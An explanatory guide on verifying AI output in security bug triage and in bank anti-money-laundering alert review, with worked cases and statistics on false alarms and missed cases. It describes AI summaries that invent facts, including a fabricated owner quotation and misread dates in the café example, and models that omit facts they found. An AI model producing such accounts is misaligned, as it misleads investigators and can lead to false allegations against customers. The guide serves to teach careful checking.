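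A model without the project's rules has to guess where the boundary lies. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), a security firm's account of a large bug-hunting effort with OpenAI, found that project-specific documentation was the best remedy. The security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at cutting false positives. The most consistent results came from projects that also kept a file listing which documents AI agents should consult. Trail of Bits does not publish a before-and-after rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A firm can still copy the method with little effort by giving its scanner the threat model from its written test.

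As with Node.js, the firm's boundary may differ from the project's. curl lets its users put line-break characters into the data they send, and its policy is to reject reports that call this a vulnerability, because curl's user controls the input. Suppose the insurer's website takes a name typed by a customer and passes it to curl unchanged. The customer can then insert line breaks into a message that the insurer's server sends to another system. The insurer would be wrong to close a report about this, even though curl's maintainers would be right to, because the insurer's own code has let an outsider's text into a place meant for trusted data.

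The memory error in the insurer's FTP report is easier to classify. An attacker who already controls a remote server can use the error to alter memory on the insurer's machine, which no server should be able to do.

### Test reachability in the firm's own deployment

The maintainers of a library cannot tell how each firm uses it. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg (2026), who maintains libcurl, describes how staff at a large US power company asked him to upgrade a libcurl.dll file that their vulnerability scanner had flagged in a Windows system directory. He could not help because one of the thousands of Windows applications that use libcurl had installed the file, and only whoever had built the file could replace it safely. A mismatched version would probably crash the application. He advised the company to find out which application was using the file.

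The scan had shown that a version with known flaws was on the disk, but not that any program loaded the file or that an attacker could send anything to it. Such scanners can also miss a real exposure, because some applications build libcurl into their own program file, where a search for libcurl.dll will not find it.

To test reachability, the engineer lists every application that contains the flawed code and checks whether each one has the affected feature switched on. For those that do, the engineer traces how outside data gets in, then sends a harmless test input through the normal entry point on a copy of the live system. If a log or debugger shows the input arriving at the flawed function, the code is reachable. To record it as unreachable, the engineer should name the barrier, such as a disabled protocol, and confirm that it is in place on the live system. An architecture diagram is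 not enough, because the live system may differ from the intended design.

The insurer's claims system accepts only HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, so a hostile garage cannot send it an FTP reply. But a search of the company's servers finds that a nightly finance job uses the same library to fetch spare-part prices from a supplier by FTP. Anyone who takes over the supplier's server, or can alter the unencrypted traffic in transit, can reach the flaw. An engineer who checked only the claims system would miss this and close the report.

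A verdict of "unreachable" can also go out of date. If a developer later enables FTP in the claims system for one garage, the verdict may no longer hold, and nobody will think to reopen an old report. The record should therefore name the setting that the verdict depends on, and the firm's process for changing that setting should refer to the record.

### Look for duplicates

A search of open reports for duplicates takes minutes and can come first, but it is often impossible to be sure that two reports describe the same flaw until someone has reproduced it. The best evidence is a shared cause, shown when one correction to the code stops both test cases from triggering a failure. Matching titles or crash locations are weaker evidence. Two separate mistakes can produce errors on the same line, and one mistake can make a program fail in several places.

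Trail of Bits considers deduplication the easiest part of the work to automate. It reports that even simple AI tools are good at matching new reports to open issues, especially when they compare the affected lines of code. The serious error is merging two different flaws, because the team then fixes one and closes both reports. Running both test cases on the finished patch guards against this.

A firm that counts public advisories will get a different total from one that counts underlying causes. On Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, one finding in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published flaws, while three findings in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP share the same advisories.

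The engineer should also check whether a fix already exists. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, expects such cases to become more common as unreported findings age. Such a duplicate is good news for a firm that only uses the software, because it can install the existing patch. But the report may also be the first sign that the firm is running an old version.

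### Reassess severity

The severity rating in an AI report is usually based on the code, with little information about how people use it. According to Trail of Bits, models rate everything critical unless someone gives them explicit guidance. The engineer should set the rating from the evidence gathered in the earlier steps, preferably before looking at the model's rating.

Anthropic's dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside security firms that reviewed its findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88% of 1,868 findings. Where they differed, the firms usually went lower, reducing 169 ratings and raising 56. Most of the reductions were from critical, a rating Claude gave to 302 findings and the firms kept for 170. The share of findings rated at least high was almost the same, at 77% for Claude and 76% for the firms.

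Maintainers appear to disagree with Claude much more. Garrity reported that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's table. VulnCheck sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers distrust other ratings. Garrity does not say how many findings he compared. The number was probably small, because maintainers normally publish a rating with an advisory and he counted only 202 fixed findings in the whole ledger. The findings he compared may not be typical of the rest.

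The direction of the gap is still plausible. Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude has no access to when it rates a flaw. Anthropic says the outside firms take this context into account, but their ratings differ little from Claude's, which suggests that they miss some of it. A firm that buys expert review of AI findings should not assume that the review has removed the inflation.

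Projects also set their severity scales for different purposes. The curl project uses four levels and refuses to issue CVSS scores. It considers how hard a flaw is to trigger, which settings the flaw requires and what damage could follow. Between 2021 and September 2026 it published only two flaws rated high, and in October it announced a third.

Mozilla, by contrast, rates a memory error as high severity when a checking tool reports a recognised symptom and a victim could trigger it by normal browsing. It generally does not try to build an exploit first, and assumes that a determined attacker could. Mozilla argues that this reduces the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for repairs. The assumption suits a browser because browsers constantly run untrusted code.

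Evidence from failed attacks supports Mozilla's caution. Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox. In several hundred attempts, it succeeded in only two cases, in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. A team that had lowered its ratings because of those failures would soon have had to revise them. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) was reporting that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user of a Linux machine greater control over it. The targets differ, so the numbers do not measure progress directly, but one model's failure to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

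A firm may need to treat a flaw as more or less urgent than the maintainer's rating suggests. curl's maintainers may rate a flaw low because few people use the option it requires, but a company that uses that option every night is still exposed. In the insurer's case, the tool rated the flaw critical, and curl's maintainers might rate it medium. The insurer treats it as urgent under its own written test because the finance server holds payment details and connects to an outside supplier by FTP. If the claims system alone had used the library, the same flaw could have waited for a routine update.

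### Fix, mitigate, accept or close with a reason

A fix must be tested to confirm that the original test case no longer triggers the fault and that the program still does its job. Ben Asher and colleagues built tools that check both automatically, but they recommend that maintainers review an AI-written patch as closely as any other. Stenberg finds that analysers can often offer a patch, though usually not a complete one. If the flaw is in someone else's software, the firm reports it to the maintainers and installs their release when it is ready.

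Mitigation reduces the danger while the flaw remains. The insurer's supplier also offers its price list over HTTPS, so the finance team switches the nightly job to HTTPS that afternoon and disables FTP. An engineer repeats the reachability test to confirm that the test server can no longer deliver an FTP reply. The library still contains the flaw, so the insurer schedules the update for its next release, because temporary mitigations tend to stay in place when the permanent fix has no date.

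If the supplier had offered only FTP, the insurer might have accepted the risk for a few weeks. To distinguish acceptance from neglect, an organisation should record the name of someone with authority over the affected system, the reason for accepting the risk, an expiry date and the events that would reopen the question, such as news of attacks.

Closing a report also requires a more specific reason than "false positive". An ordinary bug goes to the developers' normal queue. A flaw unreachable in this deployment may need another look after a configuration change, and a duplicate should link to the report that remains open. The firm can use wrong claims to assess the tool. curl's policy is to explain each rejection to the reporter, and its maintainers still fix the bugs they agree with.

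The curl project now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public, on its issue tracker, and keeps only high and critical ones private until a fix is ready. Attackers who watch the tracker can therefore learn of a medium-severity flaw before a release contains the fix. A firm that rates a flaw higher than curl does may want to have a mitigation ready before reporting it.

### How 94% and one in five can both be right

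The maintainers of curl confirmed one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in May. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed a "true positive" rate of 94.2% for its findings across all open-source projects. Five claims about one project are too few for a reliable rate, but the gap is wide enough to need explaining. Both results can be accurate, because they measure different things on different sets of findings.

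Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by that date. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and judged 6,009 valid. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, of which 1,862 had gone through an outside firm. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without that independent check, and according to the dashboard they may contain false positives. Maintainers had patched 629.

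Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The outside firms count any real flaw as a "true positive", including duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. curl's maintainers counted only what they accepted as a vulnerability under their own policy. Counting the ordinary bug in the May report would raise the result from one in five to two in five, and counting the three documented shortcomings as well would raise it to five in five, though an outside firm might not have counted them all.

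Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings for human review and reporting, so the reviewed set is not a random sample. The 94.2% rate therefore cannot be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, or to the 63% of reports that reached maintainers without such a review. curl is also an unusually hard target. Earlier AI tools had already led to two to three hundred bug fixes there in the months before the May scan, which removed many of the bugs that were easier to find.

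About 12% of the reports (629 of 5,087) had led to a patch. Maintainers had acknowledged only 3,635 of the reports, and patches take time to write and release, so the other 88% were not necessarily wrong. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than its true positive rate, but one that lags behind. Even a high patch rate would not show that users had installed the fixes.

Garrity doubted an earlier figure for the true positive rate, 91.4%, because the ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. But a withdrawal does not necessarily mean that the finding was false, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and the edit creates a new entry. A better reason not to read the rate as a measure of useful reports is his list of questions that only maintainers can answer, such as whether a flaw lies outside the project's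 security boundary.

A firm that hears a figure like 94% from a vendor should ask who judged the findings, how they chose which ones to judge, and whether duplicates and flaws nobody will fix counted as successes. It should then run the tool on its own code and calculate the share of findings that pass its written test.

### Who checked the findings before maintainers saw them

In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox. One of its researchers reproduced the first flaw on the latest release in a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues also validated it before Anthropic reported it. By the time they finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, even when Anthropic was unsure it had security implications. Mozilla was offering to do the checking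 itself, and every item came with a test case its engineers could run.

Mozilla later built its own system, in which models write and run test cases and software compares the results with known issues. Mozilla's engineers triage the bugs and write the fixes. Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. The people finding the bugs and those maintaining the software worked for the same organisation, so they could quickly correct the system when it produced unwanted reports.

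In Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models on other people's projects. OpenAI says the engineers review every security issue by hand before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, check it against the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess severity. They also write patches, but the maintainers decide what to accept and how to disclose the issues.

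| Work | Check before the maintainers saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox with Opus 4.6 (Ben Asher and colleagues) | Anthropic researchers validated the first findings; later ones arrived in bulk with crashing test cases | 112 reports, 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high |
| Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview (Mozilla) | Mozilla's own system ran test cases and removed duplicates | 271 security bugs, 180 of them high |
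| Patch the Planet (OpenAI, Trail of Bits) | A security engineer reproduced each issue and checked boundary, duplicates and severity | 19 projects in the first week; 37 of 64 proposed code changes merged by the time of the report |
| Anthropic's open-source programme, reviewed findings | An outside firm reproduced and rated each one | 1,862 reports |
| Anthropic's open-source programme, direct findings | No outside check | 3,225 reports |

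The results cannot be used to rank these methods because the projects, models and definitions differ. curl took part in Patch the Planet, and in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg reports that a week's work by a Trail of Bits engineer produced 22 issues. The maintainers treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. Trail of Bits may not have presented all 22 as vulnerabilities, so this is not a 5% success rate, but it does show that maintainers can still have much to decide after a careful outside review.

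Other maintainers have been enthusiastic, at least in the comments that Trail of Bits chose for its website. One, quoted in *From the maintainers*, says that the programme's findings were all correct and realistically rated. The same maintainer says other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project", which matches curl's experience with the May scan.

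Even with checking, there are still too few people to make repairs. A later count on the same website lists 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. Of these, 1,376 were still waiting for a patch, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472. Trail of Bits does some of the repair work itself when it sends a tested patch with a report. A firm that sends an open-source project a list of AI findings without patches adds to the backlog of repairs, even if every finding is real.

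## Checking an alert about suspicious activity

A bank analyst cannot rerun a customer's behaviour as an engineer reruns a crash, but can still check the facts behind a suspicion. The check has seven steps, and one invented case runs through all of them. A café in Ohio has used the same bank since 2021. In early July 2026 the bank's monitoring system raises an alert about its cash deposits, and a language model summarises the account:

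> Weekly cash deposits rose from about $5,800 to $14,600 between 4 May and 28 June. On 5 June the customer deposited $9,400 by courier and $9,200 at the Main Street branch, keeping both under the $10,000 limit. The owner told branch staff that he wanted to avoid paperwork. This activity is consistent with structuring. The recommended outcome is to report it.

US banks must report cash deposits that total more than $10,000 in a day. *Structuring* means splitting deposits to stay under that limit, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. The analyst therefore has to explain both where the cash came from and why it arrived in these amounts.

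### Confirm the data and the customer

The analyst starts with the account ledger rather than the summary, and checks that the alert concerns the right customer and covers the whole period. If the system has counted a reversed deposit twice, or has no records from one branch for a week, it can flag a pattern that never happened.

Missing data needs particular care. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that fills gaps in its numerical data with zeros, on the assumption that no record means no transactions. That is usually right, but a failed data feed leaves the same gap, so an account that appears to become active after a quiet month may have been active throughout.

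In the café's case, the ledger has 16 deposits over the eight weeks. They total $116,800, or $14,600 a week, which matches the summary. The owner's name and tax number match the bank's file. The analyst also notes that the deposit records come from both the branch's own system and a file from a cash courier the café began using in May.

### State what is unusual, and compared with what

The analyst should state which comparison triggered the alert, such as one with the customer's own past activity or with similar customers, because the same deposits can be unusual in one comparison and ordinary in another.

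The café used to make one cash deposit each Friday. Since May it has made two a week, on Wednesdays and Fridays. The analyst writes: "Since 4 May the café has banked two and a half times its usual weekly cash. There was no similar rise in May and June 2025." The second sentence rules out the café's normal summer trade as the whole explanation. Neither sentence mentions structuring, which is one possible explanation of the deposits and not something the analyst has observed.

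### Tie every sentence of the summary to a record

The analyst now splits the summary into separate claims and opens the original record for each. Another summary does not count as a record, even if a colleague wrote it, because it may repeat the same mistake.

| Claim in the AI summary | What the analyst finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cash rose from about $5,800 to $14,600 | The account ledger gives the same figures | Supported |
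| The café deposited $9,400 by courier and $9,200 at the branch | The courier's receipt and the branch ledger give these amounts | Supported |
| Both deposits were on 5 June | The branch deposit was on 5 June, but the courier deposit was on 6 May | Misread date |
| The owner said he wanted to avoid paperwork | Nothing in the branch notes, call records or emails | No source |
| The activity is consistent with structuring | A judgement that rested mainly on the two failed claims | Needs a fresh decision |

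The date error came from a difference in date formats. Both files contain the entry "06/05/2026", but the branch system puts the month first and the courier puts the day first. The model read both as 5 June, so it treated two deposits made 30 days apart as a same-day pair worth $18,600.

The remark about paperwork, if real, would have been the best evidence of intent in the file. The analyst asks the branch manager, who knows nothing about it, and deletes it. Softening it to "the owner may have wished to avoid paperwork" would still leave a made-up claim in the record.

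Checking each sentence of the summary cannot reveal what it leaves out, so the analyst also reads the ledger for facts that weigh against the suspicion. On 17 June the café deposited $11,200 at once, and the bank filed the routine report on it. A customer trying to stay under the limit would be unlikely to do that, although one large deposit does not show that the others were innocent.

If the summary had been accurate, the bank would have had a strong case for reporting. In the corrected version, there is an unexplained rise in cash, and three of the 16 deposits were between $9,000 and $10,000. That isn't enough evidence to support the allegation of structuring, but the bank can't close the alert yet.

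Software can do part of this step. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that gives every record an identifier and requires the model to cite one for each factual claim. A separate program then checks that the cited records exist and that amounts and dates match them, and sends the summary back if either check fails. This would catch the paperwork remark but might well pass the wrong date, because the courier's file also contains "06/05/2026".

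### Write down the best innocent explanation

Before searching further, the analyst writes down the most plausible lawful explanation and the records that would confirm or refute it. This makes it harder to accept whatever explanation turns up.

A café whose cash takings suddenly double may have started selling somewhere new. If so, it should have permission to trade there, its payments to suppliers should have risen, and its deposits should follow its trading days. If supplier payments stayed flat, that explanation is probably wrong.

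The analyst finds a city permit for a stall at a night market, held on Tuesdays and Thursdays from 5 May to 24 September. The deposits come on the mornings after the market. The café's payments to food and coffee suppliers have risen from about $4,400 to $7,100 a week. The extra purchases equal 31% of the extra cash, close to the share of takings the café spent on supplies before May, which was about 30%.

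This explains where the money came from, but not the size of the deposits. The café's till reports could explain the size, but only the owner has them. The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) recommends that analysts be able to clarify activity with customers, directly or through staff who already deal with them. The bank has to ask a question it might ask anyway, because it must not reveal that it has filed or is considering a report of suspicious activity.

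The café's relationship manager asks for the till reports as part of an annual review. Each deposit matches the cash taken since the previous one to within a few dollars, so the owner was banking everything, not holding some back to stay under $10,000. The reports come from the customer and could be false, so the analyst relies more on the permit and the supplier payments.

### Look at linked accounts

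Someone who wants to hide cash can spread it over several accounts. The analyst searches for accounts that share the café's owner, address, phone number or device, and then looks at who regularly sends money to the café or receives money from it. The owner has a personal account at the bank, but it has no cash deposits. The café's money goes to suppliers, staff and the landlord, and none goes to a recently opened company.

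AI agents can help with this search, but they miss things. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency crimes and asked them to trace the rest of the money through public records. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, their agent's searches found 85% of the relevant transfers on average, so it had no chance to report the other 15%. Of the transfers it did report, 81% belonged to the case.

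Fu and colleagues' agents started from a known crime, while a bank is trying to find out whether there was one. A bank also sees only its own customers' accounts and the payments that enter or leave them, whereas anyone can inspect every transfer on the Ethereum blockchain. So a clean search means that the analyst found no suspicious link in the data the bank can see.

### Close, keep watching or report

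The analyst can close the alert if the records explain the activity. If the explanation predicts something that has not happened yet, it makes sense to keep monitoring, and the analyst should write down a date and a figure to check it against. The analyst can do neither after suspecting a crime, or once the facts give reason to suspect one, and the case then goes forward for a report.

If the café's explanation is right, its cash deposits should fall after the market ends on 24 September. The analyst decides to keep watching and sets a review for 30 October. If the café is still depositing more than $8,000 a week in cash by then, the bank will reopen the case.

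Now suppose the permit was real but supplier payments had stayed at $4,400 a week. The café would have banked about $70,400 in extra cash over eight weeks without buying the extra food and coffee needed to earn it. Someone might be passing criminal cash through the till, and the analyst should send the case forward. The model's recommendation to report would have been right for the wrong reason. If the bank had copied the summary into its report, the police would have received a false allegation of structuring and an invented quotation, and might have missed the mismatch between the café's cash deposits and its supplier payments.

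### Write the grounds

The analyst writes the grounds from the checked records and does not edit the AI summary into shape, since an edited draft can keep errors that nobody noticed. The café note might read:

> The café's cash deposits rose from about $5,800 to $14,600 a week from 4 May. It has a permit for a night-market stall on Tuesdays and Thursdays until 24 September. Supplier payments rose by about $2,700 a week, in line with the extra takings. The deposits match the till reports. One deposit exceeded $10,000. No linked account raises concern. The AI summary misdated one deposit and attributed an unsourced remark to the owner. A review is due on 30 October.

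According to *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025), a report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, must include a narrative of who was involved, what happened, and when, where and how it happened. It also helps to say which innocent explanation the analyst tested and why it failed, because an investigator will probably think of the same one.

A bank can also collect these notes on the AI summary's errors to find out whether its model often misreads the courier's dates and, if so, correct the file format.

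### Detection models and odd but lawful behaviour

A detection model scores customers or transactions by how far they depart from a norm or how closely they resemble past cases. It would give the café's night market much the same score as a new source of criminal cash.

Some features raise a person's score because of the group that person belongs to. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a newly opened account held by a non-domestic customer, a combination that people in the field associate with higher risk across the population. A nurse who has just moved abroad and sends money home each month fits that description. Even if the association is accurate for the group, it is very weak evidence about the nurse.

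Other features depend on who the customer knows. The OCBC system counts a customer's connections to people who have been the subject of a suspicious transaction report, and the money that passes between them. This can expose a laundering network, but it can also raise the score of a landlord whose tenant the bank once reported, perhaps only as a precaution.

The analyst should therefore find out which features raised the score and whether any of them concern the customer's own conduct. OCBC uses a language model to explain the score in plain English, but that model receives only the score and the ten features that influenced it most, not the transactions. Even if its narrative explains the score perfectly, the analyst may still have to do all seven steps.

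### Alert-ranking models and past closures

Ranking models learn from analysts' past decisions and can repeat their mistakes. Even a correct closure can mislead a model, because the analyst's reasons are often missing from the data. A permit and till reports justify closing the café's alert, but the model's data might show only a small food business with rising cash and no report filed. If the model then ranks the next such alert lower, it will be copying the decision without the evidence behind it.

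*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of an insurer's data, explains that few laundering cases are confirmed in court, so researchers typically train models to predict which activity a firm reported rather than which was criminal.

Undetected crimes also cause distortion, because a model trained on confirmed cases learns mostly from criminals who were easy to catch. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) illustrates this with simulated payments. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received a confirmed label, and payments by criminals who varied their methods to avoid detection received one about half as often as payments in standard schemes. These rates were built into the simulation, so they are not estimates for real banks.

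The model can also influence the decisions that later train it. OCBC's analysts read the AI narrative while reviewing an alert, and the bank uses their conclusions when it retrains the detection model. If a persuasive narrative misleads an analyst, the bank will retrain the model on that mistake as if it were a correct answer.

Lee, the consultant who recommends learning from past closures, suggests that reviewers who correct a model should choose a reason from a fixed list. A bank could extend this to every closure, with separate reasons for "a document confirmed the explanation" and "the activity looked normal", and train its model only on the first group. The model would have fewer examples to learn from, but a document would support each one.

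### Language-model investigators and invented or omitted facts

A language model used to investigate alerts gathers records, writes an account of them and often recommends an outcome. Naik and colleagues gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple cases. When a case had several subjects and a long transaction history, they invented transactions and contacts between people, even when explicitly told not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. These models are now old, and the researchers published no error count, so the trial is better evidence of the type of mistake than of how often it happens today.

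Omissions are harder to catch because the analyst has no sentence to check. Fu and colleagues recorded both the transfers their agents found and those the agents included in their final answers. In a large case involving the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, models with similar precision differed substantially in how many of the relevant transfers they kept. A model can therefore find an important fact and leave it out of the answer the analyst sees.

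Torres and colleagues require their model to list supporting evidence separately from evidence that contradicts its conclusion or is missing. In the café summary, the $11,200 deposit would belong under contradicting evidence. If the model lists no contradicting evidence, some may still exist, so the analyst can start by looking for it.

### What tests of AI triage and report drafting have found

Banks are adopting these tools on limited public evidence. EY's *How AI is reshaping the future of transaction monitoring* reports that 30% of Nordic banks in the consultancy's own 2025 survey used AI in monitoring to some extent. EY recommends AI for writing case narratives and suspicious activity reports, but gives no error rates for either.

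Torres and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of AI alert triage. All their alerts were synthetic, and most came from a dataset modelled on a Danish bank's confidential records. They compared fixed rules, conventional machine learning and unnamed language models on how well each picked out the suspicious alerts:

| Method | Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious | Share of suspicious alerts escalated |
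|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 46% | 71% |
| Language model with the alert and transactions only | 31% | 60% |
| Language model that also retrieves policies, customer records and past cases | 49% | 73% |
| The same, with tests that change or remove evidence | 53% | 75% |

A language model without the wider records did worse than conventional machine learning. Most of the improvement came from giving it those records. Even the best system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, and almost half of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

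The full system improved the model's explanations more than its decisions. Without retrieval, 38% of the records the model cited did not exist, and the full system cut this to 2%. But 12% of the sentences in the full system's explanations cited a real record that did not contain the facts stated. An analyst who checks only that the cited record exists will miss these errors.

Analysts can also do the test in the last row of the table by hand. The system removes a record that the model marked as important and runs the model again. If the conclusion and the explanation stay the same, the model probably didn't rely on that record. For the café, the analyst could delete the two failed claims and ask whether the recommendation still makes sense.

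The best-known evidence on drafting reports is weaker than it looks. Naik and colleagues asked six investigators at a financial technology company to rate drafts from their system, which splits the work among several AI agents. They report that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time, but both figures are ratings out of five turned into percentages. The investigators rated efficiency 3.06 on average, which is 61% of 5. Calculated this way, even the lowest possible rating, 1, would count as a 20% time saving. Naik and colleagues also published no ratings of human-written drafts for comparison.

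OCBC's results come from real customers, but they are the bank's own figures. Its system looks for money mules, people whose accounts move the proceeds of fraud. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the rules it replaced, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If those rates apply to every alert, confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The increase is substantial, but some of it may reflect the AI narratives, since the analysts who confirmed the alerts had read them. A conventional statistical model selects the customers and the language model only explains the choice, so the increase is not evidence that language models judge alerts well.

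Published research on fraud and investigation gives firms little help in deciding how far to trust a model's stated confidence. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources. None gave a cost per decision or tested calibration, which is whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Gabani classified the sources alone. The review found little published work on fraud at banks, so other evidence may exist in private.

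### Sanctions matches, where identity can settle the question

Because a sanctions match depends on whether the customer is the listed person, researchers can build tests with known answers. For *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) took real entries from the UK and EU lists and created 12,200 synthetic customers, some of whom were listed people with variant spellings or slightly wrong dates of birth. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, used three language models that a bank could run on its own computers to decide which alerts to clear, and compared them with a simple rule that mainly checks dates of birth.

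For every 1,000 customers screened, the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people for further investigation, and the rule sent 24.4. The models were better at distinguishing similar surnames that belonged to different families. But they cleared about 2% of the listed people who had raised an alert. The models initially passed a safety test that Huyut had designed in advance, but he then discovered that 21 of the synthetic customers had the wrong kind of date error. When those customers were excluded, the rule cleared no listed person and all three models failed the test.

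In 17 of its 24 mistakes, one model correctly reasoned that the name and date were compatible with the list entry, but cleared the customer anyway. An analyst who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests letting ordinary software compare the dates, using the model only to judge names, and having people review a sample of the alerts it clears. He did not test this combination, and it would not help find listed people whose names never raise an alert. The standard name search in his test found every exact name but only 69% of Arabic names in Turkish spelling, a much larger loss than any of the models caused.

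### Judging monitoring by its usefulness to investigators

In the café case, the bank can at least see whether deposits fall in October. If it had filed a report, it might never have learned what happened next. Banks tend to measure what they can count, such as the number of alerts and the share that lead to a report. The Wolfsberg Group argues that relying on these figures rewards quantity, and that banks and their supervisors should judge monitoring by whether it gives investigators highly useful information.

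The Group supports its argument with figures from Germany. The country's financial intelligence unit, which collects suspicion reports from banks, received 337,186 in 2022 and forwarded 15.3% of them to law enforcement. According to the feedback it received, 95% of the resulting cases closed without a prosecution. Many reports therefore seem to achieve little, but a forwarded report can be useful even without a prosecution, because it can help investigators identify an associate or trace an asset in another case.

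A bank cannot aim to write useful reports if nobody tells it which ones were useful. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on simulating laundering data, notes that even when a reported case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely hears about it promptly, if at all. The Wolfsberg Group calls direct feedback from the authorities the best measure of a report's quality, but complains that some authorities comment only on the industry as a whole. It suggests that they could at least tell each bank whether they forwarded its reports to law enforcement.

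Until that happens, the Group proposes substitutes that a bank can consider: how complex the investigation was, whether it uncovered a network, and whether it concerned a type of crime that the government has made a priority. The Group adds in Part II of its statement that banks should grade their old reports, separate the good ones from the defensive ones, and train new models on the results.

This is probably better than training on every past report, but the grades are still the bank's opinion of what investigators want. AI drafting also makes some of the substitutes less reliable, because a language model can quickly make a thin case look complex. A bank that grades its reports this way should give credit only for links and facts that an analyst has traced to a record. Otherwise the café report, with its invented quotation and same-day deposits, might score higher than an accurate one.

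## Measuring false alarms and missed cases

A bank finds its false alarms by investigating alerts. Missed cases are harder to count because they are among the transactions that no system flagged and the alerts that software or an analyst closed. To find missed cases, the bank has to review a great many of these transactions and alerts, because real cases are rare.

### What a million transactions produce

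Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions in a month, and 500 of them are suspicious, meaning that a careful investigator with the full file would report them. A real bank never knows how many are suspicious, but we assume a number here so that we can compare each estimate with the truth.

The bank's detector flags 80% of the suspicious transactions and 1% of the other 999,500, which makes 400 real alerts and 9,995 false ones. Its precision is 400 out of 10,395, or 3.8%. Precision is this low because there are about 2,000 harmless transactions for every suspicious one, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces about 25 false alerts for each real one.

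In general, if R is recall, B is the base rate and F is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags:

precision = (R × B) ÷ (R × B + F × (1 − B))

If 5,000 of the million transactions were suspicious, the same detector would have a precision of 29%. A vendor's precision figure from one bank is therefore a poor guide to the precision another bank will get.

The bank now adds an AI triage tool that automatically closes 85% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones.

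| Group | Suspicious | Harmless | Total | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 100 | 989,505 | 989,605 | 0.01% |
| Flagged, then closed by AI triage | 20 | 8,496 | 8,516 | 0.23% |
| Flagged and left for analysts | 380 | 1,499 | 1,879 | 20% |

Analysts have 82% fewer alerts to read, and about one in five is real, up from one in 26. But the tool also closed 20 real cases, which lowered recall across the whole system from 80% to 76%. Analysts will not notice the drop because they never see those cases.

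The vendor could truthfully claim that 99.8% of the tool's closures were correct, but closing alerts at random would be correct 96% of the time, because 96% of all the alerts were false.

### How many closed alerts to check

The most direct test is to have experienced investigators fully review a random sample of closed alerts, as if the tool had left them open. Suppose the bank reviews 300 a month. Each of the 20 missed cases then has a 3.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.965^20, or about 49%. In roughly half of all months, the investigators would find no missed cases.

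By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the probability of finding no cases in the sample, which is about e^(−*rn*) for a true rate *r* and falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. For 300 alerts the upper limit is 1%, and 1% of 8,516 is about 85. A manager who reports that "we checked 300 and found none" has not ruled out 85 missed cases, more than four times the real number.

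| Closed alerts reviewed | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Missed cases that a clean sample cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | about 255 |
| 300 | 49% | about 85 |
| 600 | 23% | about 43 |
| 1,200 | 5% | about 21 |

Reviewers would need to check about 1,200 alerts, or 14% of those the tool closed, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. At half an hour each, that would take 600 hours, compared with roughly 4,260 hours to review every closed alert.

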